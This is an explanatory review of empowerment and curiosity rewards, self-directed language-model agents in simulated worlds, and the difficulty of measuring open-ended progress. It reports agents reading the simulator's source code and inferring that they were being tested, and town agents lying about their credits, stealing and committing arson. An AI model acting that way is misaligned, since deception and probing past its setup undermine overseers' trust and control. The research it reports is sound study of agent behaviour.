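Adults beat both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent, NovelD and APT, on all five measures of exploration, which covered the achievements they reached and how much of the map they visited. Children visited more of the map than any of the agents. On the other measures, they did about as well as NovelD and better than APT, except on breadth of achievement. The control agents matched adults on the average number of achievements per game, but the researchers had rewarded them for something close to that.

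These comparisons favor the people in some ways and the agents in others. The people brought years of experience, and most had played Minecraft, a similar game, though Lidayan and colleagues found that this made little difference. The agents started with no experience but received labels for objects such as trees instead of raw images. The researchers also sampled 25 games from across each agent's training, so the agents' averages include early games played largely at random. An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), found that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance.

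The APT agents had lower state entropy than the other trained agents, even though their reward was meant to encourage it. This is probably because the researchers calculated entropy from a short description of each situation (the object in front of the player, the inventory and any improvement in health, food, water or energy), while APT had to estimate it from everything in view. APT could therefore earn reward for differences that hardly matter, such as a new arrangement of trees. This is a milder form of the noisy-television problem, and it can arise in any world with a lot of irrelevant detail.

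Among adults, the players who earned more achievements also had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, this was true of entropy and empowerment but not of information gain. Children may have tried many actions that had no effect, which counts as gaining information but does not produce achievements. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding entropy early and empowerment later.

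This does not show that people were trying to maximise empowerment. The researchers calculated each player's empowerment from the results of actions the player had tried, and added it up over all situations. Players who got further in the game would therefore tend to have a higher empowerment total, whatever their motive. The study also cannot show whether agents rewarded for empowerment would explore more like people. It included no such agents, because calculating empowerment on this scale takes too much computation.

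The study also has more direct evidence on self-chosen goals, from participants who talked to themselves while playing, saying things like "I need meat!" Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often also earned more achievements. The correlation was 0.80, but with so few children the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.34 and 0.95. Asking more questions had no such relationship with achievement. Stating goals may help children explore, or children who are keener to explore may talk about goals more.

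### Empowerment in groups

Empowerment becomes more complicated when several agents share a world, because each can reduce the others' control. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat an agent's effect on its own future as a signal and the other agents' effects as noise. For an agent with one control and one sensor, their formula reduces to

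empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + signal / noise)

If the signal has a strength of 3 and the agent's sensor has a noise level of 1, the agent's empowerment is one bit. If a neighbour adds 2 to the noise, empowerment falls to half a bit. Each agent's best strategy depends on what the others do, so the program updates the strategies in turn until no agent could do better by changing its own. The agents then move in whatever direction increases empowerment most. They do not learn by trial and error, because the program already has the equations of their world.

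In one experiment, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent could twist only its own hinge. An agent has high empowerment when its pendulum is upright, because the pendulum is unstable there and a small push has a large effect on where it ends up. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright and held the other down. When they were about equally strong, both could stand upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. Shah and colleagues then changed one agent's objective to increasing the other's empowerment. With that help, the other agent could stand upright in cases where it had been too weak before.

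They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Left alone, the flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When every agent sought empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 with a single leader served by the other 99, the followers travelled in the opposite direction to the leader.

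These social-looking patterns depended heavily on the researchers' choices. Shah and colleagues chose angles as what the agents would try to control, and also set how far ahead the agents looked, how strong they were, and whose empowerment they tried to increase. They stress that the choice of what agents sense matters. An earlier experiment by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner used a similar principle, keeping as many future views open as possible, and produced a flock that stayed together and moved in one direction.

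Other agents can also provide new ways to collect reward without achieving anything. Belikov imagines two agents that exchange messages. If one sends a random symbol from a set of 32 and the other gives a predictable reply to each, the sender has five bits of empowerment, more than the forager gets from the dial. The agents could trade meaningless messages indefinitely.

Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve this, and proposes changing the world instead. Every action would use energy, and tiredness would reduce an agent's empowerment by making its movements weaker and less reliable. The agent would then have to leave the dial to find food, even though eating earned no reward. Competitors could also disturb a comfortable agent, unless each stayed with its own toy. Belikov plans to test these ideas in a world of predators and prey. Even a mixture of rewards could stop leading to new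 behaviour if the agent found a limited set of controllable patterns and kept cycling through them.

### Self-chosen targets under a designed rule

Researchers designed all five intrinsic rewards, and an agent maximises each one as it would a game score. Changing whose empowerment a pendulum maximised was enough to turn it from a rival into a helper.

These agents choose their own goals in the sense that their targets depend less on the designer than targets in hide-and-seek or XLand do. The two-wheeled robot's program did not specify an interest in the middle pitches. That interest came from what the robot had already learned and what it could still learn from the toy, and the same program in another room would have led to other interests.

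But those goals are usually short-lived. The progress-driven forager leaves the door as soon as its predictions stop improving, even if the door leads to food. People drop things out of boredom too, but they also keep working towards results they care about after the learning has slowed. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would keep a goal once the intrinsic reward for it had gone.

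An agent can also make steady progress on things that are not worth learning. A forager could spend its life memorising the pattern of leaves on one tree after another and earn a learning-progress reward for each. The adults who played Crafter probably avoided this partly because they already knew that trees provide wood and that people make tools from it. An agent that starts with only an intrinsic reward has to discover which kinds of knowledge are useful, and the reward does not favour them.

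## Observations of language-model agents left in simulated worlds

An agent run by a language model already has some idea of which kinds of knowledge are useful, because people have written so much about the subject. It can plan a route, write a program and explain how a lever works before it takes its first step in a simulated world. Researchers can therefore study what a capable agent does when nobody gives it a task, without waiting for these abilities to appear.

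### Smallville, Voyager and Project Sid

*Generative Agents* (2023), the best-known early experiment, placed 25 characters run by a language model in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character kept a log of what it observed, looked up the entries that seemed most important, and from time to time wrote down broader conclusions. The researchers wrote an identity for each character and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters then invited one another to it.

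Voyager (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play Minecraft. The researchers prompted the model to keep proposing new tasks so that Voyager would discover as many different things as possible. Whenever Voyager completed a task, it saved the program that had worked so it could reuse it later. Project Sid (2024) put large populations of agents into Minecraft, where they took on specialised roles and spread a religion. The agents set their own short-term goals, but within personal traits and community objectives that the researchers had supplied.

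These runs were short. According to *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), Smallville's lasted up to seven simulated days and Project Sid's lasted four hours. In all three projects, people had also written an identity or an overall aim into the prompts, so the agents were filling in the details of goals they were given.

### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, connected an ordinary coding assistant, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. They call the combined agent Eko. The island has flat-topped hills of different heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring that Eko can carry. Eko reads a list of every object's name, position and size, but gets no pictures. It has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.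 New cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough, but nothing Eko does earns a score.

Thirteen copies of Eko each spent 30 hours alone on a separate copy of the island. A program opened each session with the word "Begin". When the agent stopped, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, the program cleared the agent's conversation and restored the island. Only a folder of text files survived. The agent kept one file for events and another for knowledge and techniques. The model's weights never changed, so anything the agent learned had to be in that folder.

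All 13 agents started from the same state, but their histories soon diverged. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one in its second hour and another only in its last. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, bowled the rock at ten cubes set up as pins, and built a heart as a memorial after throwing the ring into the sea. Agent 12 drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents rested, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

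In early runs, agents read the island's source code or worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment, and began to write notes about what it was testing. Cloos and colleagues then confined each agent to its own folder and island.

### Four signs of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, which they drew from classic studies of play in people and animals:

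- **Self-imposed rules.** One agent placed eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** The same agent began with a simple game of throw and catch, and over the following hours turned it into juggling with a cube, the rock and the ring.
- **Make-believe.** Another agent arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and, when the real time reached 16:00, went to stand in for the hour hand.
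- **Activity for its own sake.** Agent 10 recorded 50 cycles of juggling two cubes, then noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds. A cube needs about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down once, so the agent had been catching the cubes just after releasing them. It cancelled the record, added pauses and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

Another language model, Claude Opus 5, did the scoring. It read the records of three agents at a time, each run by a different Claude model, with the models' names removed. It picked out episodes and rated each one from 0 to 100 on every sign, using examples of human play as a guide. For self-imposed rules, simply moving a ball towards a target would score 0, requiring exactly three bounces before each attempt would score 50, and inventing a full set of rules, with a boundary, a throwing line and a requirement of five hits in a row, would score 100.

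Over the first ten hours, agents run by Opus 4.7 had total scores about five times those of agents run by Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models. But the totals add up all of an agent's episodes, so an agent that does more things gets a higher total even if no single episode is more playful. The scores for make-believe also depend on language. For example, twelve cubes in a circle are a clock only because the agent called them one, although the judge had instructions to count only what the agent also acted out. The scoring supports the claim that the behaviour has the form of play, but Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents enjoyed it.

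### What thirty hours taught them

To test whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers gave each of the 13 experienced agents four tasks, with an hour per task on a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen new agents, identical except for their empty memory files, attempted the same tasks.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-cube towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
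| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, so building more requires making cubes with the rock. Nearly all the experienced agents had already discovered how to do this. The best of them built 16 towers, while the best new agent built six. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. That alone is moderate evidence, but the results for the Spire also suggest that experience helps. The height of the tallest tower showed no gain, perhaps because a new agent can learn to stack cubes within the hour.

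The tests do not show that play was a particularly good way to learn, because Cloos and colleagues compared 30 hours of free activity with no activity, rather than with 30 hours of assigned exercises or random exploration. All four tasks also took place on the island where the agents had lived. The agents' general abilities came from the language model, and their time on the island added local knowledge, such as a ten-step route up the Spire, that might be useless anywhere else.

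Deleting parts of the memory files gave more direct evidence of how the agents learned. The researchers chose three agents, removed every mention of one belief from each, and ran the original and edited versions five times on every task. Without its notes on making cubes, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, and its other scores did not change. So the skill depended on the written notes, at least in this agent. Because each set of five runs retested the same agent's memory, the result is reliable for that agent but is weak evidence about the other ten.

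Some of the notes were wrong, and an agent that trusts its own mistaken note may never repeat the experiment that would correct it. Agent 7 had recorded that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this note, the agent built taller towers. Agent 12 had labelled as "verified" its belief that jumping barely lifts the body off the ground, and had advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never set foot on a hill, either in its 30 hours or in the tests, although the other agents had learned to jump onto them. Two experienced agents built towers only four cubes high, lower than any new agent's.

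The most surprising discovery concerned throwing. Agent 1 knew that a cube thrown straight up from the ground reached a height of 19.55 units. When it threw one during a jump, it expected about 26 and measured 32.24. It guessed that the cube had kept some of its body's upward speed. If so, a cube thrown on the way down should be slowed, and might not rise even as high as one thrown from the ground. It tried this and measured 16.27. The simulator's code confirms the explanation:

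cube's velocity = throw + fixed upward boost + 0.35 × body's velocity

Cloos and colleagues had not known their island worked this way, because an AI coding model had added the last term without being asked. Six of the 13 agents discovered the effect. After the researchers erased the effect from agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a cube on the Spire. But it put more objects on the Spire in the other Spire task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

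### How much the prompt did

The agents had no assigned task, but a file called SOUL.md gave them a personality. It contained the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." and said that they loved exploring and learning new things. This looks a lot like an instruction to explore, which would weaken any claim that they explored spontaneously.

The researchers therefore ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. These agents took up about the same range of activities, so the description of Eko as curious was probably not the main cause. But the memory files still came with their original instructions, which asked the agent to record techniques and hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Anyone who follows them is likely to run experiments. The comparison also covers only which activities the agents took up, not the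 four tasks.

The agents chose what to do next, but a program kept them active by sending automatic messages. The model frequently signalled that it had finished. When agents ran in one long session, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers cleared the conversation every hour.

Changing the model had a much larger effect than removing the personality. Cloos and colleagues kept SOUL.md and the full prompt but ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Both groups took up far fewer activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. The island was the same for all the agents, but each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, which may account for part of the difference.

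Models also behave differently from one another without a simulated world. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. They had a memory and could message a human operator, but had no body. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents took up projects. One agent invented a variant of an algorithm based on ant trails, wrote the code and looked for bugs in it. In all three runs with Claude Opus 4.1, the agents turned to philosophy, mostly about their own nature. Other agents ran experiments on themselves, such as trying to predict their own next action.

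Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for this behaviour. The evidence is limited to three runs per model, and the prompt mentioned exploration, but the consistency suggests that a model has its own habits in any situation without a task. Some of these habits may come from the company's choices in the instruction training that follows pretraining, and not directly from human writing.

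### Five towns in fifteen days

Emergence World, built by the company Emergence AI, adds other agents and a threat of death. Akkil and colleagues at the company ran five separate towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The towns had more than 40 places to visit, and the agents had over 120 tools, including ones for voting, writing blogs, paying one another, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Agents died if they ran out of energy, and they needed credits to recharge it. The towns had the same rules, roles and starting conditions, and differed only in the language model that ran the agents.

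| Model | Alive after 15 days | Life in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | No violence, theft or arson; 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Crimes mounted steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Violence and arson; everyone dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few crimes and no votes |
| All four models | 3 of 10 | Many votes, little agreement and 237 crimes |

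Akkil and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the models' characters. They ran each set-up several times and report that the overall outcome was consistent, but they give figures for only one representative run of each, so readers cannot see how much the runs varied. The ten agents in a town also react to one another, so they are not ten independent tests. In the Grok town, a punch in the first hours brought immediate retaliation, and within 90 minutes there were threats and a theft. The town might have been calmer if it had started differently.

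Agents in the stable town were also less honest than the table suggests. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits and found 18 cases in which agents in the Claude town begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town. The Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution but created only one new tool, which they used six times. A growing body of laws is weak evidence that an agent world keeps producing new abilities.

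In the mixed town, Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent in their own town. The two Claude agents committed three violations between them, while the ten in the Claude town had committed none. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the population around it. The Grok figures fit that conclusion, but the Claude evidence is weaker because one agent committed all three violations on a single day, against a neighbour who had twice burned down its home.

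These agents received far more direction than Eko did. Every prompt listed four needs (knowledge, self-care, energy and influence), and every role came with a "north star" goal. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. The intelligence specialist was told to take what it could and turn secrets into leverage. The prompt also listed punching as a way to gain influence, but added that violence was a crime. The towns show how different models act on the same mixed instructions, but they are poor evidence about goals that arise without instructions.

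### Letting a model set the tasks

OMNI-EPIC (2024), which Clune helped to develop, sets an agent's tasks in a loop:

1. A language model reads descriptions of earlier tasks, including failures, and proposes a new one in words.
2. It writes a program that creates the simulated world for the task, together with the reward.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting.
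4. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning. If it succeeds, the task joins the collection from which later ones grow.

Step 3 would probably stop a forager from memorising the leaves of tree after tree, because a language model would reject the second tree as too similar to the first. But the model would probably also reject a useful skill if everyone who wrote about it found it dull.

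Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini that sees a game's screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. Most of its game training data came from recordings of people playing. It then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks, most of them suggested by people. On the games it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players. NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes Julian Togelius of New York University, who called the result interesting. He said earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded, and described playing in real time from the screen alone as "hard mode".

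After this training, SIMA 2 can practise without people. Gemini proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and a Gemini-based model estimates how well it did. The attempts become training data for the next version of the agent. SIMA 2 can also practise in worlds made by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, which generates 3D surroundings from a text description or an image and updates them as the agent moves. Google DeepMind reports that SIMA 2 learned to do tasks it had previously failed, in games it had never seen and in Genie worlds, with no further human recordings. The Decoder's *Deepmind’s latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* compares the approach to Voyager's, although SIMA 2's experience changes the network itself, whereas Voyager only added programs to a library.

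According to Google DeepMind, researchers in reinforcement learning had until recently avoided the questions of which goal an agent should pursue and how to measure its progress. SIMA 2 leaves both to Gemini. This solves a practical problem, since commercial games rarely provide a usable score for tasks such as finding a campfire. But Gemini's choice of tasks and its judgments of success then shape everything the agent practises. If Gemini mistakes a torch for a campfire, SIMA 2 will learn to find torches. Only the game is new to the agent, although the company describes it as learning new skills from scratch. The agent still struggles with very long tasks and has a short memory, so it is not yet suited to a month alone in a generated world.

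### Recalled or developed?

Much of what the Eko agents did seems to be recalled from human culture. Nothing on the island resembles Orion or a Christmas tree, and an agent that knew nothing of human culture would be unlikely to stand among twelve cubes as the hour hand of a clock. Some of their beliefs also came from outside the island. Eko concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because its shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, but the simulator does not simulate aerodynamics. The apparent advantage came from comparing unlike measurements.

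Cloos and colleagues argue that recall cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents acted in a world that did not exist when the model was trained and acquired knowledge there that later helped them. This argument works for knowledge, since agent 2 could not have learned from any text that throwing this rock makes more cubes. But it does not establish where the goals came from. Agent 2 could have learned how to make cubes in this world, then used them to build a tower because its training data included people building towers.

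Some goals are harder to classify. One agent decided to put a cube on every one of the island's eleven hills in a single session, which it called a "Grand Slam". Nobody had written about those hills, though completing a set is a familiar kind of goal. Agent 12 wrongly concluded that it could not climb and spent most of its 30 hours drawing on the ground. If the false belief led to the drawing, then the agent's goals came partly from its experience on the island, even if the butterfly and the sailboat it drew came from human culture. The researchers could test this by deleting the belief, as they did with agent 7, and then leaving the agent without a task. Their deletion tests measured only how well agents did on assigned tasks.

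Agent 12 also kept drawing for 25 hours with no reward from the island, probably longer than a curiosity reward would have kept an agent at one activity. But its memory file helped it continue. At the start of each session, it read the list of figures it had already made and chose one that was missing.

Several experiments could help to separate recall from development:

| Test | Result if goals are recalled | Result if goals develop in the world |
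|---|---|---|
| Describe the island to the model and ask it to predict 30 hours of activity | The predictions cover late activities as well as early ones | Later activities depart from the predictions |
| Replace names such as "Spire" with random labels, and make the physics unfamiliar | The same hearts, clocks and sports appear | The agents pursue goals that make sense only in the new world |
| Swap factual notes between agents, leaving out any mention of goals | Each agent keeps its old interests | Interests change with the facts |
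| Train a model on text that never mentions throwing games | The agents invent no throwing games | Some agents invent them anyway |

The prediction test is the cheapest. All the island runs together cost about 8,000 dollars, and asking for predictions would cost almost nothing. The results need careful interpretation, because a model may fail to predict a goal that it would still recall in the right situation. Swapping notes has a similar weakness. An agent that learns it can climb might recall mountaineering from human text when it would otherwise have recalled drawing. The world would then have influenced the agent's choice, but only among goals that human text supplied.

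Training a model on text with references to games filtered out would address this most directly, by removing one of those choices. It is also the most difficult test, because such references appear throughout human writing and pretraining a capable model is very expensive. A small model would cost less, but Haiku's play scores were only about a fifth of Opus's, and a model small enough to train for a single experiment might not invent any games even if its training text were full of them.

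## The track record, and why progress has been hard to show

The most capable agents in simulated worlds, including Eko and SIMA 2, got most of their abilities from human text before they entered those worlds. Researchers have been building worlds where agents start from scratch for more than 30 years, counting from Tierra, but none has produced anything nearly as general as a current language model.

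### Language models by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

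The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that applies to the new tasks too, the true figure behind the 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An agent trained from scratch in Craftax could not start on such tasks, because it cannot read the instructions.

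The models are better at some tasks than others. METR also had them design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. So the models got their breadth from human text, and much of the speed of their progress since then has come from training on designed tasks with automatic checks. Neither kind of training left a model to develop its own goals.

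| Research programme | Starting point | Broadest result | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution without a reward | Simple programs or random networks | Parasites, and foraging far from water | The world in which it evolved |
| Reward-trained agents | Random networks and a designed reward | Learning a new task in a few tries | New tasks made from familiar parts |
| Curiosity and self-chosen goals | Random networks and an intrinsic reward | Progress through video games without a score | Mostly the game used for training |
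| Language models, then designed tasks | Human text | Software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more | Most subjects that people write about |

### No agreed score

Developers can compare two versions of a language model with a single number, usually the model's average surprise at text it was not trained on. The surprise at each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. A probability of 1/8 therefore scores three bits, and 1/4 scores two. The measure is precise enough to reveal small gains, and these compound, so fifty improvements of 2 per cent each multiply to a factor of about 2.7.

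Agent worlds have nothing like this. Researchers wait for behaviour that may not emerge, and results often differ between runs. Suppose tool use has a 50 per cent chance of emerging under one design and a 60 per cent chance under a new one. A laboratory would need nearly 400 runs of each design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. Bejjani's group began with four runs. A laboratory could therefore make steady progress for years without being able to detect it.

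Julian Togelius discussed the difficulty of writing a benchmark in *Endless Frontiers?*, an ICML workshop talk. Arcade-style games have tightly defined tasks, fixed viewpoints and mostly static worlds. These features make them good benchmarks but also produce brittle policies that fail outside the game. An open world avoids the brittleness but has no common scale for comparing players. If one player builds a castle and another breeds sheep, nobody can say who did better, and awarding points for castles makes the game a narrowly defined task again. Togelius doubts that treating open-world games as standard reinforcement learning problems is the best way forward, and expects more from agents that construct their own challenges and environments. He also points to a Minecraft competition in which programs try to build believable settlements.

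Hidden tasks of the kind Sigaud and colleagues suggest are a partial solution, because they work only until laboratories start designing agents with those tasks in mind.

But the lack of an agreed score cannot be the whole explanation. Craftax has one, and in 2024 neither curiosity nor automatic curricula raised it much on the full game. Language models are also becoming harder to measure, as METR complains in the full title of its report. But they had a good score in the years when it mattered most, and investors could use it to estimate what a larger model would achieve.

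### Worlds that run out

An agent stops learning once there is nothing left for it to learn in its world. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) therefore sets two requirements for a simulated world. Making the agent larger should never bring diminishing returns, and even the best agent of a given size should never stop learning.

The forager's grid fails both. The forager can be on any of 36 squares, hungry or not, and thirsty or not, with six possible actions, so the complete table of estimates has 36 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 864 entries, and room for more would be useless. XLand's successor is vastly larger, but AdA's progress there still began to level off after about a month.

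Designers can answer this by creating worlds as they go, with a language model writing new tasks or a system like Genie 3 generating new environments. A world that never runs out of things to learn is not hard to build. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* describes a prediction problem that can in principle contain any computation, so no finite agent will ever master it. But what an agent learns from such a problem may be of no use to anyone. Human text is finite too, but it is more likely to teach something useful, because people wrote nearly all of it thinking someone might want to know what it said.

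### Goals that come in with the design

Researchers who have no score to measure progress tend to adjust a world until something interesting happens. If they stop when the creatures start to hunt, then hunting was in effect their goal, even if it appears nowhere in the program. Luck makes this worse. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 designs, each with a 10 per cent chance of producing something striking by accident. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, and the laboratory will probably publish that one.

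Hide-and-seek is the best-documented example of how much design details matter, since removing the random walls eliminated at least two of the six stages. Defenders can fairly reply that language models contain vastly more human input than any agent world. The designer's influence does no harm if the aim is only a capable agent, but it undermines a claim that the agents' goals arose in the world. Researchers could remove much of the doubt by fixing the design in advance and publishing every run, including the uninteresting ones.

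### The price of experience

Trial and error can only reinforce what an agent has already managed to do. Suppose making a tool takes ten correct actions in a row, with six to choose from each time. An agent acting at random will succeed about once in 60 million (6¹⁰) attempts. A written recipe lists all ten actions in a sentence. A model learning from text also gets feedback at every word, while one learning from games of Go gets one result after a couple of hundred moves.

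An XLand agent can be roughly compared with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, because the two took similar amounts of computation to train. Eight chips of the kind DeepMind used could perform at most about 4 × 10²¹ operations in the 46 days that one XLand agent needed, not counting the processors that ran the world. Estimates for GPT-2 are of the same order. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, though it often lost the thread. The XLand agent could do things GPT-2 could not, such as improvise a ramp, but only in a world of coloured shapes. If the aim is broad ability, training on text looks like a much better use of computation.

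This is one comparison at one scale, and the skills are very different. It also shows how little computation has gone into agent worlds. GPT-3 used about 80 times as much as that XLand agent, and GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used more than 200,000 times as much as the agent. Perhaps agent worlds would improve dramatically with the same computation. Without a score, nobody can plot a curve to predict whether they would, which has probably also discouraged investment.

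### Leaving the simulator

Agents adapt to the world they train in, including its errors. In hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to ride boxes, which works only in that simulator. Most of their other skills barely helped on new tasks, even inside the same simulator.

Training in the real world avoids the problem but is slow and sometimes dangerous. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a discussion among physicists about the magnets that steer protons around CERN's Large Hadron Collider. An agent could learn to control them by trial and error, but a single error could melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer, one of the physicists, said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, as in Go, but that any experiment on a physical system takes time and money. Silver, also on the panel, recommended using it where mistakes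 are small enough to learn from.

In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the investor Sonya Huang told Sutton and Javed that the newest self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulation. He expects that they built it, trained in it, found that the car behaved differently on the road, and went back to fix the simulation several times. That work is worth doing for cars, but a world meant to prepare agents for everything would need the same work on every part of it, including parts its engineers do not understand.

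A more hopeful view draws on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared model of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that, if this is true, an automatically generated curriculum may converge on the process that produces reality, and an agent trained on it would cope with the real world immediately. This is most plausible for worlds that a network has learned from real video, which contains information about friction and faces that a hand-written grid lacks.

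### Cycling and forgetting

A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of adjustable numbers, so learning one thing can overwrite another. If food lies to the left all winter and to the right all summer, a forager that updates its network at every step may have lost its winter route by autumn. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Populations can forget in a similar way. In rock-paper-scissors, when nobody has played rock for a long time, the players lose the habit of countering it with paper, and rock comes back.

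Language-model developers mostly avoid forgetting during pretraining by mixing all the text together, so the network learns from different subjects side by side. They then freeze the network before people use it. But an agent living one long life gets its experience in whatever order it comes.

Networks can also become worse at learning new tasks. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, with a new pair in each of a long series of tasks. Although the later tasks were no harder, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, which is about what a network with no hidden layers achieves.

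Sutton, who worked on that study, calls forgetting "totally curable". In the Sequoia interview, he proposes that the network learn a separate learning speed for each of its connections, so that most would hardly change when a new example arrives. He also proposes continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing some of the network's units with new random ones, because ordinary training uses up the network's initial randomness. Javed says that developers could not add these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. He and Sutton hope to combine the methods within a couple of years.

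Some forgetting is unavoidable and even desirable. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* divides the average error of a limited agent into two parts, which correspond closely to forgetting and loss of plasticity. An agent with a full memory can reduce one only by accepting more of the other, unless it uses its memory better. Training against old opponents, the usual remedy when rivals cycle through the same strategies, also takes up part of every agent's training.

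### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton think the field has a deeper problem, which affects language models as much as agent worlds. Their big world hypothesis is that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy, let alone find it. Javed presented the hypothesis in 2023 at a seminar hosted by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta (*AI Seminar Series 2023*, 2023).

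Suppose the forager lives on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares and can remember 100 of them. If it learns once and then stops, it will know one square in 10,000. If it keeps learning and forgetting as it walks, it can always know the ten-by-ten patch around it, which is nearly all it needs for its next few steps. A small agent in a big world therefore does better by continuing to learn than by looking for a final answer.

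More computing power does not remove the problem, because the world includes other computers. Javed points out that two of the largest systems could not fully model each other, since each is as complex as the other. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes a similar idea by treating the agent as part of the computation that produces its world, so the agent is smaller than the whole however large it grows. In the paper's tests, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting.

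The hypothesis is an argument against relying on any fixed dataset, including the internet. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He sees language models as evidence both for and against this argument. They used enormous amounts of computation successfully, but he expects the limits of human text to hold them back.

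In the Sequoia interview, Sutton objects to simulators because the world is so much larger that "any simulation of it is microscopic". He argues that a program that generates artificial data is small, so the world it produces is small too, and leaves out things like the wear in a robot's motors or the thoughts in another person's head. Javed adds that somebody has to decide which artificial data is good. To simulate a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, engineers would need an expert on echolocation, but they wouldn't need one if the drone learned from its own flights. Javed does see value in simulation if the agent learns the simulator from its own experience and corrects it when a prediction fails.

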